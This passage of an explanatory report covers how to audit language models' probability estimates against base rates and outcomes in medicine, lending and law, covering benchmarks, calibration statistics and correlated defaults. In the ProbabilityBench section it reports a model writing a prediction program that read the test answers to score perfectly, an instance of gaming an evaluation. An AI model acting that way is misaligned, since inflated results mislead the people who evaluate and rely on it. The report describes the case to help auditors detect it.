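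The mathematics for the error rate ε partly carries over to an outcome's base rate, although the two are different quantities. Giving a rare outcome a 2% chance is equivalent to being 98% confident that it will not happen, so the outcome's rate can replace ε if most stated probabilities are close to that rate. The threshold for a 2% outcome is then 50 cases. That makes sense because, even if the 2% is correct, there is a 36% chance of seeing no events in 50 independent cases.

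The word "undetectable" is too strong, however, because Wang derives the threshold for errors about as large as ε, and auditors can find larger errors with less data. If a model gave a 50% chance to outcomes that happen 2% of the time, 20 cases would almost certainly reveal the error, because the model would predict 10 events and probably none or one would occur.

The cube-root rule also assumes that an auditor is estimating an entire calibration curve and that the stated probabilities can take any value. Many base-rate checks can avoid these assumptions. The error in an estimated average follows the ordinary square-root rule behind the table above, so four times as many cases halve it. If a model rounds to multiples of 10%, as those tested by Gu and colleagues usually did, it can give only 11 different answers, and the auditor can count the outcomes at each one without assuming a smooth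 curve. Wang accepts that the square-root rule applies when a few numbers are enough to describe the miscalibration.

Wang also proves that nobody can measure a model's calibration without the correct answers to at least some of the questions, even by asking another AI to judge. The proof compares a calibrated model with one that is wrong by the same amount everywhere, since their outputs could be identical. A published base rate would still distinguish the two cases because it is outside information about outcomes. It would not help if a model's errors cancelled out, which is a known weakness of checking only an average.

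### Why defaults in a recession break the simple test

Wang's proofs and the O/E interval both assume that the cases are independent. Loans made in the same economy are not independent, because a recession causes many borrowers to default at once. Similarly, an epidemic can affect many medical cases at once, and a court ruling can affect many legal cases.

The standard *binomial test* calculates how likely the observed number of defaults would be if every loan defaulted independently at the stated rate. In the earlier example, small firms had a default rate of 3% in eight ordinary years, 8% in two recession years and 4% over the long run. With 10,000 independent loans a year and a true rate of 4%, the observed rate would be between 3.6% and 4.4% in about 95% of years. A model that always stated the correct long-run rate would therefore fail the test in all ten years.

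The dependence between any two borrowers can be weak and still cause this. If defaults were independent, both members of a random pair of firms would default in 0.16% of cases (0.04²). In this example they both default 0.20% of the time, which is a correlation r of only about 0.01. But a large portfolio contains millions of pairs. The number of independent loans that would carry as much information as n correlated ones is

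n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

For 10,000 loans from a single year, this is about 95. A million loans would only raise it to 96.

If the lender's 2,000 loans have this correlation, the same correction means they provide only as much information as about 92 independent loans, and the interval for O/E widens from 0.54–0.83 to roughly 0.24–1.8. The narrow interval still shows that the model's probabilities were too high for that year. But the wide one includes 1, so a single year's results can't show that the model overstates risk over the long run.

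Bank supervisors face this problem when they check banks' own estimates of default risk, which help determine how much capital a bank must hold. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, reviewed the available tests in its 2005 *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems*. One approach builds the correlation into the test. In the standard model, a borrower defaults when a score combining the state of the economy and the borrower's own luck falls below a threshold. The Basel capital formula for large companies sets the correlation between borrowers' scores at 12% to 24%. The correlation between scores is a different quantity from the correlation of 0.01 between defaults, and is usually much larger.

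If the correlation between borrowers' asset values is 12%, the default rate in a large portfolio with a true long-run rate of 4% would exceed 10.4% in one year out of 20. A test that allows for this would reject a stated rate of 4% only if more than 10.4% of the loans defaulted. It would rarely reject a correct model, but it would also miss many bad ones. If the true rate were 6%, the test would detect the error in only about 14% of years.

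The Committee's review also covers a test that treats each year's default rate as one observation. The test allows for any amount of correlation within a year, but it assumes that the years are independent, which may not hold because a recession can last more than a year. For the ten years in the example, the test gives a 95% interval of about 2.5% to 5.5% for the long-run rate, so even after following 100,000 loans, the bank could not rule out either 3% or 5%. The review concluded that statistical tests alone were not enough to validate a bank's estimates, and supervisors also examine the data and methods behind them.

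The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, took a simpler approach in its 2019 instructions for reporting validation results. Banks must report a *Jeffreys test*, which is related to the binomial test and also treats defaults as independent. It checks only for understated risk, because that error could leave a bank with too little capital. The lender's model predicted 120 defaults and only 80 occurred, so it would pass easily. An auditor acting for borrowers has to test for errors in both directions, because borrowers may pay more or lose a loan when a model overstates their risk.

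## Do language models know the base rates?

A model that hasn't learned how common a disease is will probably misestimate a patient's chance of having it. But a model can have learned the rate, or been given it in the question, and still fail to use it. An auditor who wants to fix the problem needs to know which happened, because adding the rate to the prompt won't help if the model doesn't use it.

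Researchers can check whether a model gives accurate base rates by comparing its answers with published figures. To test whether it uses a base rate when estimating a probability, they state a rate in the question, change it, and see how much the answer changes.

### Ten US datasets and two ways of asking

Plečko and colleagues built a benchmark, or standard test, of 169 tasks from ten US datasets, including the census bureau's yearly survey, three health surveys, surveys of drug use and household finances, and federal records of degrees, jobs and arrests. In 75 of the tasks, a single trait such as age defines each group. In the other 94, which use four of the datasets, two to five traits define the group and the outcome is always yes or no.

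The researchers asked about each group in two ways. First, they asked a plain question with lettered answers, such as "Has a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?" They read the token probabilities of the letters and averaged over different orders of the answers. Second, they asked "What is the probability that a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?" and offered 22 options: 0%, 100% and twenty bands of five percentage points each. They used the model's most likely option as its answer, taking the midpoint if that option was a band.

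Models did much better when asked for the probability, as one would expect if a yes-or-no question leads them to give the most likely answer. The best open-weight models averaged 41 out of 100 on groups with one trait and 33 on groups with several, compared with best scores of 22 and 17 on the plain questions. Further training on samples from the same datasets helped only a little.

Models did best on arrests, degrees, occupations and the census questions. The agencies publish the detailed tables online for all but the census questions, so the models may have learned the exact figures. Plečko and colleagues looked for signs that models had memorised the questions and found none, but a model could learn a rate from a table without seeing the question.

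### How the choice of baseline shapes the verdict

To score a task, the researchers averaged the absolute gap between the model's answers and the survey rates, weighting each group by its share of the population. They then compared this error with that of a crude guess:

score = 100 × (1 − model's average error / crude guess's average error)

Negative scores count as 0. For a yes-or-no outcome, the crude guess is 0%, 50% or 100% for everyone, whichever is closest to the truth.

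Suppose a disease affects 5% of one group and 17% of another group of equal size, so the overall rate is 11%. A model answers 10% and 25%, which puts its average error at 6.5 points. Its score depends heavily on which guess marks the zero point:

| Guess that marks zero | Average error of the guess | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 39 points | 83 |
| 0% for everyone | 11 points | 41 |
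| 11% for everyone | 6 points | 0 |

The benchmark would use 0% for everyone here and give the model 41. The guess of 11% would itself score 45.

In the real data, the overall rate was similarly hard to beat. Plečko and colleagues ran two of OpenAI's commercial models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, on 63 of the tasks with several traits. Both did better than the open-weight models. But always answering with the overall rate scored 46, and the researchers note that if that score were set as the zero point, every model would score close to 0. They conclude that the models lack robust knowledge of real-world rates.

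That conclusion is fair if the alternative to asking a model is to look up one published figure. But it understates what the models know, because the constant answer uses the true overall rate, which is already knowledge about the world. A score below 46 also doesn't mean a model knows nothing about differences between groups. The model in the table correctly put the second group well above the first, but scored worse than the constant answer because both its estimates were too high.

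The scoring rule also penalizes overstatement more than understatement. For a rare outcome, a model that doubles every rate has an average error equal to the overall rate, so it scores 0, the same as a model that answers 0% for everyone. A model that halves every rate scores 50. If the rate is below 1.25% in every group, even a model that always chooses the correct band scores 0, because the lowest band is scored at its midpoint, 2.5%. An auditor should report the direction of the errors and the ratio of the average answer to the true rate alongside the score.

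Plečko and colleagues also tested whether web search would help by letting GPT-4.1 search for each question in 11 tasks on which it had scored 0. It scored 0 on all 11 again. But few websites publish rates for groups defined by several traits at once. Because the scale stops at 0, GPT-4.1's errors could also have shrunk considerably without raising its score. The test is weak evidence on whether search helps with a rate that is easy to look up, such as diabetes by age. Both commercial models date from 2025, so current models may do better.

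### How many real cases is a model's estimate worth?

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) compared models' estimates with those from small samples of real data. The researchers calculated 178 statistics, 74 from a national health survey, 61 from a database of company finances and 43 from job listings. These include averages, such as average body weight, as well as rates. Most describe a group that meets up to three randomly chosen conditions, such as adults with diabetes whose blood mercury is within a certain range. Figures for such groups are unlikely to appear in a model's training text.

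Each model gave a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values. The researchers compared the centre of this distribution with an estimate from a few cases drawn at random from the group. Across six models, the centre's average error was generally at least as large as that of an estimate from five cases, and for some models it was much larger.

The results for o4-mini show how often its estimate was closer to the truth than the estimate from real cases, and how often combining the two beat using the cases alone:

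| Data source | Model beats 5 cases | Model beats 30 cases | Model plus 5 cases beats 5 cases | Model plus 30 cases beats 30 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health survey | 74% | 38% | 70% | 50% |
| Company finances | 51% | 51% | 70% | 82% |
| Job listings | 37% | 9% | 71% | 71% |

A rate estimated from only five cases is easy to beat. If 11% of a group has a disease, a random sample of five people will include nobody with it more than half the time. The company figures are odd because estimates from 30 cases were no harder to beat than estimates from five. A few enormous companies probably dominate those averages, so a sample of 30 that misses them is not much better than a sample of five.

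Combining even a poor estimate from a model with the rate in a small sample can improve accuracy, because the two usually have different errors. If the true rate is 11%, the share in a sample of five people is typically off by 14 points. If the model's estimate is also typically off by 14 points and the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the average of the two is typically off by 10 points, as accurate as a sample of ten. With 30 people, the sample's typical error is 5.7 points, and giving the model's estimate the weight of five more people lowers it only to 5.3. This is the actuaries' credibility formula with k = 5 and the model's estimate in place of the broad class's rate.

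The comparison also gave the models an advantage on rates. The estimates from real cases started from the assumption that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely, which pulls estimates from small samples towards 50%. For a disease with a rate of 11%, the estimate from five people would average 22%, and a person who knew only that the disease was uncommon could guess more accurately.

Renda and colleagues also found that all the models tended to overestimate. A lender or clinic with only a few local cases could still benefit from blending in a model's estimate. But an auditor shouldn't use the blended estimate to check the same model, because it would contain some of the error the auditor is looking for.

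### Simulated patients

Another way to test a model's knowledge is to have it generate many people and compare them with a real population. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) did this with four inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7). The prompts described people from 120 demographic groups and told the models to answer according to how likely the symptoms were in each group. Each model answered two wordings of the prompt 30 times per group, for a total of 28,800 responses.

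One of the questionnaires was the PHQ-8, which asks about eight symptoms of depression and gives a score from 0 to 24. A score of 10 is the usual threshold for moderate depression. Keough compared the simulated scores with those in NHANES, a US health survey. The survey doesn't record gender identity, so the main comparison used only the 14,400 responses for cisgender people.

The simulated averages were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group that Keough could check, while the average for real adults was about 3. Of the simulated people, 18.2% scored 10 or more, compared with 7.5% of real adults. The gap was largest, at 5.5 points, for simulated people on low incomes, whose descriptions also mentioned Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. The gap falls to 4.2 points when they are compared with low-income adults on Medicaid.

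The choice of benchmark explains some of the remaining gap. The survey data came from interviews conducted from 2005 to 2018, and people may report more symptoms when they fill in a form privately. Respondents to the 2021–2023 survey answered privately, and their scores were higher. Using those scores narrows the gaps by about a point but doesn't close them. The prompts also resembled a screening appointment, so a model could reasonably have put the person in a higher-risk reference class than all adults. Keough estimates that about half of the overall gap would remain if the models' scores were compared with those of ordinary primary-care patients.

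None of the 14,400 responses reached 20, the threshold for severe depression, although about one adult in 170 does. A higher-risk class can't explain that absence. More than half of the responses scored between 5 and 9, compared with 15% of adults. The scores were narrow partly because the models answered the same few descriptions repeatedly, and Keough warns against comparing their spread with the population's. But the most common simulated score was 8, and if the models had simply been describing the most typical adult, their scores would have been too low, because the most common real score is 0.

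A direct question returns one rate, while a set of simulated people lets an auditor check the share above any threshold, the differences between groups, and which symptoms occur together. For example, Black adults in the survey scored 0.33 points higher than White adults on average, but the simulation showed no clear difference. An auditor who checked the simulated patients one at a time would have missed such problems, because 97% of those with scores of 10 or more satisfied a rule that doctors use to check whether symptoms are consistent with depression.

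But a model might correctly state that about 7.5% of adults score 10 or more and still generate too many depressed patients, so a failed simulation doesn't prove that it lacks this knowledge. Asking the same models for the rate directly would help to show whether they lack the knowledge or fail to apply it in simulations.

Studies that use models to simulate survey respondents have found similar errors. In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026), two models captured the broad health differences between Colorado and Mississippi but greatly underestimated the share of people without health insurance. *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports that models preserved differences between groups in circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes. Base rates for illness or default are more like circumstances than attitudes, so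 the attitude results may understate how well models know them.

A good average score can also hide errors in the differences between groups. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) tested several models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, on questions about happiness, politics, religion and trust. It measured how close the models' answers were to each group's real answers and, separately, how well they reproduced which groups were alike and which differed. On scales where 1 is perfect, the median was 0.83 for closeness and 0.06 for the pattern of differences. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that four models predicted individuals' answers to a US social survey no better than a table of typical answers by demographic group.

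### When a model has the rate but doesn't use it

Psychologists call the failure to use a known rate *base-rate neglect*. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard example, breast cancer screening. Suppose 10 of 1,000 women have cancer and the test detects 8 of them, but also gives positive results for 99 of the 990 women without cancer. Only 8 of the 107 positive results, or about 7%, are correct. When asked how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer, many people, including doctors, answer 80%, the share of cancers that the test detects.

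Early chatbots were inconsistent on this problem. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, tried a version of it in March and August 2023. ChatGPT-3.5 got it right in March and wrong in August, while Google's Bard did the reverse. GPT-4, tested only in August, got it right. When the researchers removed the numbers from the question, Bard answered 80% and the two GPT models answered 10%. The intended answer was 7.7%, and the researchers counted both answers as errors, though 10% is far closer. Without numbers in the question, a wrong answer could come from not knowing the rates or from not using them.

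A correct answer to such a famous problem may only show that a model has learned the formula. Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, designed a test that makes this easier to detect. They told models that psychologists had written descriptions of 100 professors, 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities. The models read a description of a man called Jason and gave the probability that he was a computer scientist. Li and Rui then swapped the numbers, so that only 25 were computer scientists, and asked again.

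This design doesn't require anyone to decide how informative the description is. Because the description is the same in both versions, it should multiply the base-rate odds by the same factor. Those odds are 3 to 1 in one version and 1 to 3 in the other, so a model's odds for Jason should differ by a factor of nine.

Given a neutral description of someone from a group that was 75% computer scientists, GPT-4o correctly put the probability that the person was a computer scientist at 75%. It also correctly answered 25% when the group was 25% computer scientists. When the description fitted the stereotype of a computer scientist, it answered 78% and 74%. If 74% was right for the group with fewer computer scientists, the answer for the other group should have been 96%. All six models tested made the same kind of error with stereotyped descriptions. Their odds changed by a factor of between 1 and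 2.6 from one group to the other, when they should have changed by a factor of 9. People made much the same error in older experiments. Changing "indicate your probability" to "compute your probability" could be enough to make the models apply the correct rule.

Li and Rui also found that a model could give different figures for the same rate depending on the task. When they asked GPT-4o what share of graduate students were in agricultural and veterinary science, it answered 2–4%. When it judged whether a particular student was in that field, it used 10–30%. A correct answer to a direct question therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will use the same rate when it judges a particular case. Li and Rui recommend putting base rates in the prompt, but their experiment with professors shows that this may not be enough.

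More recent studies only partly answer this question. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found errors of judgment in three older models, and prompts meant to reduce these errors made them slightly worse. But its figures combine base-rate neglect with other biases, such as a preference for the status quo. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on judgments about people and reports that the models' conclusions broadly agreed with their stated assumptions. In one experiment, though, each model treated the evidence as conclusive in at least 95% of its answers. Conclusive evidence makes the base rate irrelevant, so those answers don't show whether a model would use the rate when the evidence was weaker.

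*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models gave the probability of a statement before and after reading a sentence that made it more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water festival nearby. In all 15 set-ups, the probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. Jhang had no benchmark for how large these changes should be, so the results don't show whether the models gave the starting probability its proper weight.

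An auditor can adapt the test with the professors to any current model and any field. For a loan, the auditor could describe the same borrower in two separate conversations, giving the default rate for similar businesses as 2% in the first and 10% in the second. That change multiplies the base-rate odds by 5.4, so a model that answers 5% in the first conversation should answer about 22% in the second. This assumes that the borrower's details are equally informative in both versions, so the prompt shouldn't suggest that the higher rate comes from a different kind of business.

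## How do models' probabilities for individual cases compare with outcomes?

A model can know a base rate and apply it correctly but still misjudge what the details of a case imply. To test for this, researchers need cases with known outcomes, or simulated cases with exact probabilities. They also need a baseline to compare the model with. The simplest one predicts the group's actual rate for every case.

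### Medicine

Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, tested ChatGPT on the records of 216 patients at a hospital in Antalya, Türkiye, who had all had a brain haemorrhage from a burst aneurysm. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 Thinking each patient's records up to day 1, then up to day 3, then up to day 5. Each time, they asked in a new chat for the percentage probability that the patient would develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, in which part of the brain loses its blood supply, typically 3 to 14 days after the bleed. Two intensive-care specialists judged the same records. A separate panel decided which patients had developed the complication. It reached a verdict on 201 patients, 60 of whom (29.9%) had developed it.

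A perfectly calibrated forecaster has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The last column gives the rate that each fitted line implies for patients to whom the model gave 50%:

| Records up to | AUC | Intercept | Slope | Implied rate at a stated 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.703 | −0.04 | 0.81 | 49% |
| Day 3 | 0.709 | −0.24 | 0.90 | 44% |
| Day 5 | 0.747 | −0.35 | 0.97 | 41% |

The model's average predicted risk was close to the observed rate with the day-1 records and somewhat too high by day 5. Its Brier scores were between 0.183 and 0.189, better than the 0.210 that predicting 29.9% for every case would have given. But by the formula for the O/E ratio, with only 60 events, chance alone could move the ratio by nearly a quarter either way, so the average day-1 prediction could still be moderately wrong.

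The specialists ranked patients about as well as the model, with AUCs from 0.71 to 0.76. They chose among four probability ranges, such as 26–50%, instead of giving a percentage, so their calibration can't be fairly compared with the model's. When Ay and colleagues sorted the model's answers into the same four ranges, its day-1 AUC fell to 0.666, and they could no longer show that it came within 0.10 of either specialist's. A simple score for brain swelling on the first scan had an AUC of 0.716, and the model did not clearly beat it at any stage.

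The model missed fewer cases than the specialists, but only because it rated fewer patients as low risk overall. Of the patients who developed the complication, the model rated 3–12% as low risk, compared with 12–23% for the specialists. Of those who did not develop it, the model rated 30.5% as low risk, compared with about 53% for the specialists.

The main weakness is that some forecasts came after the complication had appeared. Sixteen of the 60 patients already had documented signs of it by day 5, so the later records could include its effects. Among the 185 patients without such early signs, the AUC was 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71 at the three stages, so the extra days of records made no clear difference. The base rate is also uncertain, because the study left out 13 patients who died before day 5 and the panel could not decide on 15 patients, who were among the sickest. If all 15 had the complication,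 the rate would be 34.7%.

A larger study shows that a model can rank people well while greatly overstating their risk. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested three inexpensive models on 2,186 second-year students at a Chinese university. The models received each student's questionnaire scores for anxiety and other symptoms, but not depression, and estimated the probability that the student had scored at least 53 on a separate depression questionnaire. Overall, 24.4% of the students had scored that high. The study compared the models with logistic regression and XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, both trained on data from 1,560 first-year students at the same university.

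| Forecaster | AUC | Intercept | Slope | Implied rate at a stated 50% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.846 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 56% | 0.129 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.818 | −0.95 | 0.89 | 28% | 0.157 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.834 | −1.21 | 1.04 | 23% | 0.167 |
| Logistic regression | 0.844 | −1.39 | 0.96 | 20% | 0.174 |
| 24.4% for everyone | 0.5 | n/a | n/a | n/a | 0.185 |

All four systems beat the constant forecast, and they ranked in the same order among 2,258 third-year students, 27.9% of whom were above the cutoff. Logistic regression had the worst intercept, probably because of a training setting. As in the Sichuan infection study, the researchers gave the groups above and below the cutoff equal total weight. Only 16.3% of the first-years were above it, so this weighting would inflate the predicted odds about fivefold, and the intercept implies that they were about four times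 too high. The poor intercept therefore doesn't show that language models are better calibrated than simple statistics.

Calibration here depended on both the model and the prompt. The table shows each language model with its more successful prompts, which included two worked examples for GPT and four for Gemini. Without examples, Gemini's Brier score was about 0.29, far worse than the constant forecast, although its AUC was still above 0.81. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, ranked students poorly with the plainest prompt, with an AUC of 0.62, but had a Brier score of 0.173. With two examples, its AUC was 0.82 and its Brier score was slightly worse, at 0.178.

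GPT's answers were also unstable. Over ten repeats, they fell on both sides of 50% for 23.6% of the third-years, compared with about 1.5% for Gemini.

The study's main weakness is that its outcome was a high score on a depression questionnaire, not a diagnosis. The students filled in all the questionnaires in the same survey, and the anxiety score alone had a correlation of 0.60 with the depression score. The models were therefore inferring one set of answers from closely related ones, which is easier than forecasting an illness.

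Earlier models did much worse. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,500 cases from each of two hospital datasets. For one dataset, the models had to predict whether a patient would go home within 24 hours. GPT-4 had a Brier score of 0.251, about the same as if it had answered 50% every time, while decision trees trained on the hospital's records scored 0.134.

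The other task was to predict whether an emergency patient would move to intensive care within 24 hours. GPT-4 scored 0.219 and the trees scored 0.042. GPT-3.5 scored 0.060 even though it hardly ranked patients better than chance. A forecaster that ranks patients so poorly can't do much better than giving every patient the base rate, so the base rate must have scored about 0.06 or less. GPT-4's score was therefore more than three times as high as the base rate's, which is worse. The prompt asked for a prediction and the likelihood that it was correct, so some of the error may have come from converting that likelihood into a risk of transfer.

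### Agreement with a risk calculator

Checking a chatbot's ten-year heart attack probabilities against outcomes requires following patients for years. A quicker method is to compare its answers with those of a calculator such as SCORE2, which doctors in Europe use to estimate ten-year cardiovascular risk. This only tests whether the chatbot matches the calculator, which may be wrong for the patients in question.

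Suppose a calculator gives 1,000 people an average risk of 12%, but only 80 of them (8%) go on to have a heart attack or stroke. A chatbot that also averages 12% matches the calculator's average but overstates the risk by half. A chatbot that averages 8% has the right average, although it appears 4 points too low when compared with the calculator. The NICE Framingham formula, which overstated risk in British patients, would have misled an auditor in this way.

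Agreement with a calculator is better evidence if researchers have recently checked the calculator against outcomes in a similar population. Even then, the auditor should report the result as agreement with the calculator.

### Finance

ProbabilityBench uses simulated companies, so every case has an exact probability of default. Dai and colleagues gave each company a sector, a stage of the business cycle and eight characteristics, such as cash flow and access to refinancing, each at one of three levels. They also added a random shock that is not in any memo. A company defaults if its cash flow, cash reserves, refinancing and the shock add up to less than its debt payments.

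Each memo leaves out some of these facts, so many different companies fit it. The exact probability of default is the share of those companies that default, weighted by how common each kind of company is.

The healthcare business with a 12.3% chance of default shows how this works. Under the simulation's rules, the facts in its memo imply 5.5 units of cash and 2 units of regular debt payments, which leaves 3.5 units. The memo does not reveal the company's cash reserves, which may be 1, 3 or 5 units, or how much of the original loan falls due soon:

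| Loan principal due | Share of such companies | Chance of default | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 48% | 0% | 0 points |
| 3 units | 27% | 1.4% | 0.4 points |
| 6 units | 25% | 47.7% | 11.9 points |

The contributions add up to 12.3%. Nearly all the risk comes from companies that owe 6 units and have only 1 in reserve, because 97% of those default.

Dai and colleagues scored each answer by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact probability:

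p · ln(p / q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Here p is the exact probability and q is the stated one. A perfect answer scores 0. If the exact probability is 12.3%, an answer of 25% scores 0.05 and an answer of 50% scores 0.32. The score doesn't depend on which companies defaulted, so luck doesn't affect it.

The researchers compared 16 models on lending and on two other simulated tasks, predicting whether a journal would accept a paper and whether an AI had leaked a secret. Eight were ordinary language models and eight were "decision models", which return a probability directly instead of writing text. Each model saw 25 example memos with their outcomes and then judged up to 900 new memos per task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the most accurate on lending and leaks, and GPT-5.6 Terra was the most accurate on journal acceptance. More expensive models did not always give better probabilities.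 The cheapest model, Perplexity Decider, cost a hundredth as much as Sonnet per unit of input text.

In this simulation, 21.1% of companies default within a year. Always stating that rate would score about 0.30 on lending, and always stating the 24.1% acceptance rate would score about 0.36 on peer review, as calculated from the benchmark's published settings.

Giving models more examples did not always improve their forecasts. Dai and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna and a decision model called Jev between 0 and 50 examples. On lending, both models improved, Jev more than Luna. On peer review, Jev's score improved from 0.248 to 0.203, but Luna's worsened from 0.199 to 0.411. Luna's peer-review forecasts were clearly better than the constant forecast without examples but worse than it with 50. A lender who pastes past loans into a prompt should check that this improves the answers.

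A few examples also give an unreliable estimate of the base rate. Among 25 companies with a true default rate of 21%, the observed share will often be as low as 13% or as high as 29%. A model can't look up the true rate, because the economy is fictional.

In another experiment, the researchers let Luna write prediction programs with access to the test answers. One program got every lending case right, although the exact probabilities implied that even a perfect forecaster would average only 97.5% from those memos. The program had looked up the answers, and its accuracy fell to 83.8% when the researchers removed the answer file. Nobody knows the highest achievable accuracy for real loans, so a model whose training data covered famous bankruptcies could seem to have forecast them.

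A simulation can't show whether a model's probabilities match how often real companies default. Dai and colleagues chose the rules, and the memos already contain judgments such as "strong cash flow", so the models did not have to read any accounts. The simulated companies also default independently of one another, unlike real borrowers in a recession. A check against real outcomes should use loans made after the model's training data ends. It would still cover only approved applicants, so its results might not apply to rejected ones.

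### Law

In their civil-litigation study, Lera and colleagues estimated the chances that the plaintiff in a real lawsuit would win, lose or settle. A language model extracted facts from 835,190 filings and orders. Decision trees, not a chatbot, produced the probabilities by combining these facts with the results of similar earlier cases. The researchers trained the trees on the earliest 80% of cases and tested them on the latest 20%. They made a new forecast at each filing, using only what was on record by then.

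The outcome forecast as most likely was correct for 61% of filings. Always predicting settlement, the most common outcome in the test filings, would have been correct for 45%. A simpler version that used only basic facts, such as the court, area of law and types of party, was correct for 58%. Adding the text of the filings, similar cases and the histories of judges and law firms raised accuracy by only 3 percentage points overall, and not at all in the hardest cases.

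When the system gave a plaintiff more than a 90% chance of winning, the plaintiff won in 97% of filings, and when it gave more than a 90% chance of losing, the plaintiff lost in 95%. It was this confident about only one filing in twenty. Lera and colleagues suggest that many clear cases end without a real contest, for example because the defendant never responds. As with the brain-haemorrhage patients, a longer record didn't make the outcome clearer. Among cases of similar length, the forecasts were no more certain late in the case than at the start.

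These results have two main weaknesses. Hidden settlements appear as losses in the data, so some forecasts of a loss that were scored as correct may have been for cases that settled. Long cases also count more than short ones, because the researchers scored every filing separately.

Studies of the US Supreme Court have mostly reported the share of correct predictions, which depends on how often the Court reverses the lower court. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a language model on 15 years of briefs, rulings and oral arguments. The model correctly predicted 74% of the justices' votes and 82% of case outcomes in the term that began in October 2024. A website that pools human predictions got 80% of votes and 76% of cases right. Stiglitz also cites a test in which general-purpose models, without special training, got 76% to 82% of the previous term's cases right.

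The Court usually reverses more of the rulings it reviews than it upholds, so someone who always answers "reverse" will be right more than half the time. If the Court reversed 60% of rulings in a term, 82% accuracy would beat that strategy by 22 points. If it reversed 70%, the gain would be only 12 points, or about seven cases in a term of 55. The F1 score, which Stiglitz also recommends, has the same problem, since always answering "reverse" at a 70% reversal rate would earn 0.82 out of 1 for predicting reversals.

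One term is also a small sample. The model got 45 of 55 cases right, which gives a 95% interval of about 70% to 90% for its accuracy. That range includes the human crowd's 76%, or about three fewer correct cases. Stiglitz reports that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, but a constant forecast equal to the reversal rate would also be well calibrated. A better test would compare the model's Brier score with the constant forecast's.

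In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case from the term that began in October 2025. They concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability, because much of the accuracy on individual votes reflected the justices' familiar ideological positions. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

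Counting correct votes can hide this kind of error. Suppose a model predicts a 6–3 split and the Court rules unanimously for the side the model predicted would win. The model gets six of the nine votes right, but it wrongly predicted that the justices would disagree. It would be fairer to compare the model's vote predictions with a forecast based on how each justice usually votes.

*Predicting Workers' Compensation Dispute Outcomes with Large Language Models* (Manathunga and Doan, 2026) tested whether eight older models could predict who would win workplace injury disputes in North Carolina. The models received either the list of disputed issues (6,103 cases) or the official findings of fact (14,225 cases). Given the findings, they matched or beat conventional text-analysis methods trained on thousands of these cases.

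An insurer could not rely on that result when deciding whether to deny a claim, because the findings usually emerge through testimony at the hearing, and the study assumes that both sides know them in advance. The findings may also reveal which evidence the official believed. The list of issues is a fairer test because the parties know it earlier. The outcome labels are partly subjective, since an analyst had to decide who had won when each side got part of what it wanted. The task was to name a winner, so it can't show whether parties given a 70% chance of winning win 70% of the time.

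### Comparing the three fields

Medicine provides the clearest evidence that language models can beat the base rate. Compared with a constant forecast, GPT-5.5 Thinking reduced the Brier score by 10–13% for the brain-haemorrhage patients. For the second-year students, GPT-5.4 mini reduced it by 15% and Gemini 3 Flash by about 10%. These gains are modest, and XGBoost, trained on local records, reduced the score by 30% for the same students. A hospital with enough data of its own would probably do better training a conventional model.

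When the medical models were wrong on average, they usually overstated risk. This happened with the students, with the later brain-haemorrhage forecasts and, most severely, with the DIASENTINEL diabetes model. The size of the error varied too much between models and prompts for one correction to work for all of them.

In finance, ProbabilityBench measures the error in each probability exactly, but only for fictional companies. A lender can use its results to help choose which models to test, but not to determine how far a model's 5% estimate for a real restaurant is likely to be from the truth.

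In law, the system built by Lera and colleagues predicted outcomes clearly better than always guessing the most common one, and its most confident forecasts proved accurate. This is evidence for decision trees trained on court records, but it doesn't show that a chatbot's stated chance of winning is reliable. The Supreme Court and workers' compensation results don't show this either, because they mainly measure how often a system picked the right side. To test a chatbot adequately, researchers would ask it for probabilities in newly filed cases, wait for the outcomes, and compare its Brier score with the score from always predicting the usual rate for the same court and type of claim.

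## Can probabilities be right overall and wrong for particular groups?

A model can understate the risk in one group and overstate it in another, and the two errors can cancel in the total. Suppose a model gives each of 4,000 patients a 10% chance of developing an illness within a year, and 400 of them develop it:

| Group | Patients | Cases the model implies | Actual cases | O/E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
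| Women | 2,000 | 200 | 240 | 1.2 |
| Men | 2,000 | 200 | 160 | 0.8 |
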